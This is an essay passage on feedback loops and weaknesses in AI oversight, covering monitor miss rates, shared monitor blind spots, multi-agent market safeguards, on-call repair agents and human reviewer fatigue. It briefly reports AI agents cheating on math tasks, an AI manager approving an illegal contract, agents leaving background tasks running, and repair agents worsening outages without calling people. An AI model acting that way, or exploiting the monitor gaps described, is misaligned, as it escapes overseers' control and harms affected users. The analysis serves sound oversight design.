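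The rates are also uncertain and vary between tasks. With only 52 dangerous actions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the same feature missed 81% of dangerous actions and refused 19.8% of harmless ones in a stress test. Both rates are worse than Anthropic's, so the difference comes from harder cases rather than a different balance between false alarms and misses. A company needs rates from its own tasks before it can do this calculation.

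Other ways to reduce runaway feedback also weaken oversight. A monitor that reviews only one action in five raises a fifth as many false alarms, but it can catch at most a fifth of the dangerous actions. A checker limited to five objections can't report a sixth fault. If a monitor waits ten steps before it intervenes, some alarms will resolve themselves, but a real fault has ten more steps to spread.

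#### Stable and useless

A loop can also be calm because the monitor and the agent share blind spots. Suppose half of all dangerous actions fall into a shared blind spot, and the monitor catches 83% of the rest. It then catches only about 42% of all dangerous actions. It also refuses fewer actions, so the exchange ends sooner and the log looks better. The lenient AI manager at Anthropic's shop had this problem when it praised the illegal onion contract.

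A monitor may raise few objections because the work is good or because the monitor is missing errors. Planting known errors in the work can show which. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends this test for human reviewers, and it should work equally well on AI monitors. The planted errors have to come from outside the system, because errors invented by the worker's own model probably won't test the monitor's blind spot.

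### Agents that police or report one another

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, consider a future in which many AI agents trade services and delegate tasks to one another. They propose to keep this market safe through rules as well as through the design of each agent, and several of the rules would damp feedback loops:

- Small fees on interactions would make rapid exchanges expensive.
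- Circuit breakers would start by slowing particular agents and, if necessary, pause all non-essential activity.
- After a full halt, activity would resume only once the overseers had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

These measures are sensible because they get stronger as the disturbance grows. Tomašev and colleagues also want overseers to be able to track and stop work that an agent has passed to others. Otherwise, stopping one agent could leave its delegated tasks running, like the background programs that Ash left behind.

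Their proposals for reputation carry more risk. An agent that breaches trust could quickly lose its credentials and have its deposit frozen. If other agents' reports could trigger this, a false report would remove a healthy agent before anyone had checked, as premature timeouts did in Isis. A reputation system could also amplify disputes if it gave less weight to reports from agents with poor reputations, because an accusation would then make the accused agent's defense less credible.

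Tomašev and colleagues avoid part of this problem by proposing that an agent permanently lose its deposit only after an independent AI overseer has verified that it acted maliciously or negligently. The decision then doesn't depend on the accuser or the accused, provided the overseer has better evidence than their accounts. They also point out that layers of defence are robust only if they mostly fail for different reasons. A market in which the traders, judges and overseers all run on the same model wouldn't meet that condition.

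Agents sometimes report one another without any such rules. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a group of Google DeepMind agents that worked on math problems and could communicate publicly or privately. Some began to cheat and others later challenged them, both without outside intervention. The agents also had a private channel for reporting bugs or grievances, but nobody actively monitored it. An agent that reports misconduct to an unread channel is much like AnomieBOT, which could repair an article but couldn't stop the bot that kept breaking it.

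Krishnan (2026) argues in *How to control an agent swarm* that language models are gullible and easily influenced by one another's messages. Agents may therefore believe false accusations in one another's reports. If each agent that believes a false report convinces more than one other on average, the report can spread through the group. Requiring agents to send reports to a person or program with access to the logs, instead of to one another, would prevent this.

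When the agents belong to different organisations, it may be unclear who can end a dispute. Reid and colleagues, in their report for the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), warn that failures can arise between agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. Either owner can easily break a loop between two agents by switching off its own, so each organisation should keep the power to do this without the other's consent. In a larger network, withdrawing one agent may leave other loops intact.

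### Agents that keep services running

Some engineers want AI agents to take over *on-call* work, which means responding at any hour when a website or other service fails. The developer Boris Tane, who has started a company to pursue this idea, argues that agents can already do most of it. Agents would investigate alerts and fix what they could. They would call a person only for a new problem, and would have the evidence ready.

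Control theory supports part of the case for having AI oversee AI, because quick corrections are safer than late ones. Suppose a fault affects twice as many customers every five minutes. An agent that responds after one minute finds 15% more customers affected than at the start, while a person who needs 20 minutes to wake up and log in finds 16 times as many.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, expects such agents to succeed in many cases but also to cause strange and serious outages. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, compares them to automatic control systems. A controller has to be complex to handle many kinds of problems, but its complexity makes the whole system harder for people to understand when it fails. Hochstein imagines an outage unfolding like this:

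1. A complex fault occurs that the agents can't fix.
2. The agents try anyway, and their attempts make it worse.
3. A person joins late, either because an agent finally asks for help or because somebody notices the damage.
4. The person has to understand the original fault and everything the agents have changed, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

AI agents that monitor and repair a system create a feedback loop, because they respond to a system that their own repairs have changed. If a repair takes ten minutes to show its effect and an agent checks after two, the agent may conclude that the repair failed and make another. Agents could also undo one another's repairs.

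Hochstein's argument is a forecast based on aircraft accidents in which automation behaved unexpectedly and on the surprising behaviour of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident. Hochstein doesn't cite an outage of the predicted kind, but does identify a real weakness in Tane's plan. The agent decides when to call a person, so it won't call anyone if it wrongly believes it is making progress.

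The two positions are compatible because agents could shorten most outages and still make a few much worse. An average repair time would hide the bad cases. A company could get much of the benefit at lower risk by allowing each agent only a few repairs per incident, with enough time between them for the effects to appear. When an agent reaches its limit, an independent program should call a person. That person also needs a single switch that removes the agents' permission to make changes, so that they can't interfere with the repair.

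### Whether capable agents would notice and stop

Better models might make many of these precautions unnecessary by recognising a loop and ending it. Some evidence supports this. The two agents that a researcher told to answer every message from each other stopped after about an hour, and the DeepMind agents challenged cheating without being asked.

An agent can recognise a loop only if it sees enough of it. Late corrections make oscillations slow, so an agent that starts each task with an empty context may never see a full cycle. In a circle of several agents, each may receive only reasonable requests from its neighbour. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* similarly argues that many risks exist only at the level of a whole population of agents, so oversight methods designed for single agents may not work at that level.

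Recognising a loop also doesn't determine whether the writer or the checker should give way. If both give way at once, they only swap positions, and if only one does, it may be the one that was right. Looking for loops also won't catch groups that have settled on a shared mistake, as in the debate experiments, because they are no longer in a loop.

Capable agents will probably make the simplest livelocks rare. Limits on rounds and spending will then take effect less often, but there is little reason to remove them, because a limit that never takes effect has almost no downside.

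### People as a brake

Most of these designs rely on a person when the agents get stuck. How well this works depends on what the person has to review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a coding agent's commands. Each session included one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while a classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers refused the command when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

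The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users have. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that its classifier does better than people. But the gap is so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the work of oversight itself causes this decline, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". Approving a long series of mostly harmless actions tires people, and relying on agents gradually erodes the skills they need to spot mistakes. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan is already under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt, and there is still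 limited evidence on the long-term effects of working with agents.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible slower loop that runs through the human reviewer. Tired reviewers would approve plans that sound fluent, and the developer would treat those approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them. The agent would then produce smoother plans that are easier to approve without reading. This would be positive feedback, but nobody has measured it.

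People seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run single actions but reject 39% of plans. They may also reject plans more because plans are more often wrong or a matter of taste. Even so, a person's time is probably better spent approving plans and settling disputes that have reached their limit than approving every step.

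In the earlier example, a person who reviewed everything would look at 1,000 actions to find ten dangerous ones. A person who reviewed only the actions that the two-stage classifier refused would look at about 12, eight of them dangerous, and would be much more likely to stay alert. But that person would never see the one or two dangerous actions that the classifier missed. The only way to find those is to check approved actions occasionally.

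Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and planted errors, which work even after a reviewer's judgment has declined. They also mention "guardian agents", which could watch for signs that a reviewer is losing focus and alert or assist that person. This would create another circle, because the person would supervise the agents while an agent supervised the person. A guardian that simplified what a tired reviewer saw could make the reviewer even less attentive. It would be safer to let the guardian call a second reviewer or require a break, without letting it influence what the reviewer sees or approves.
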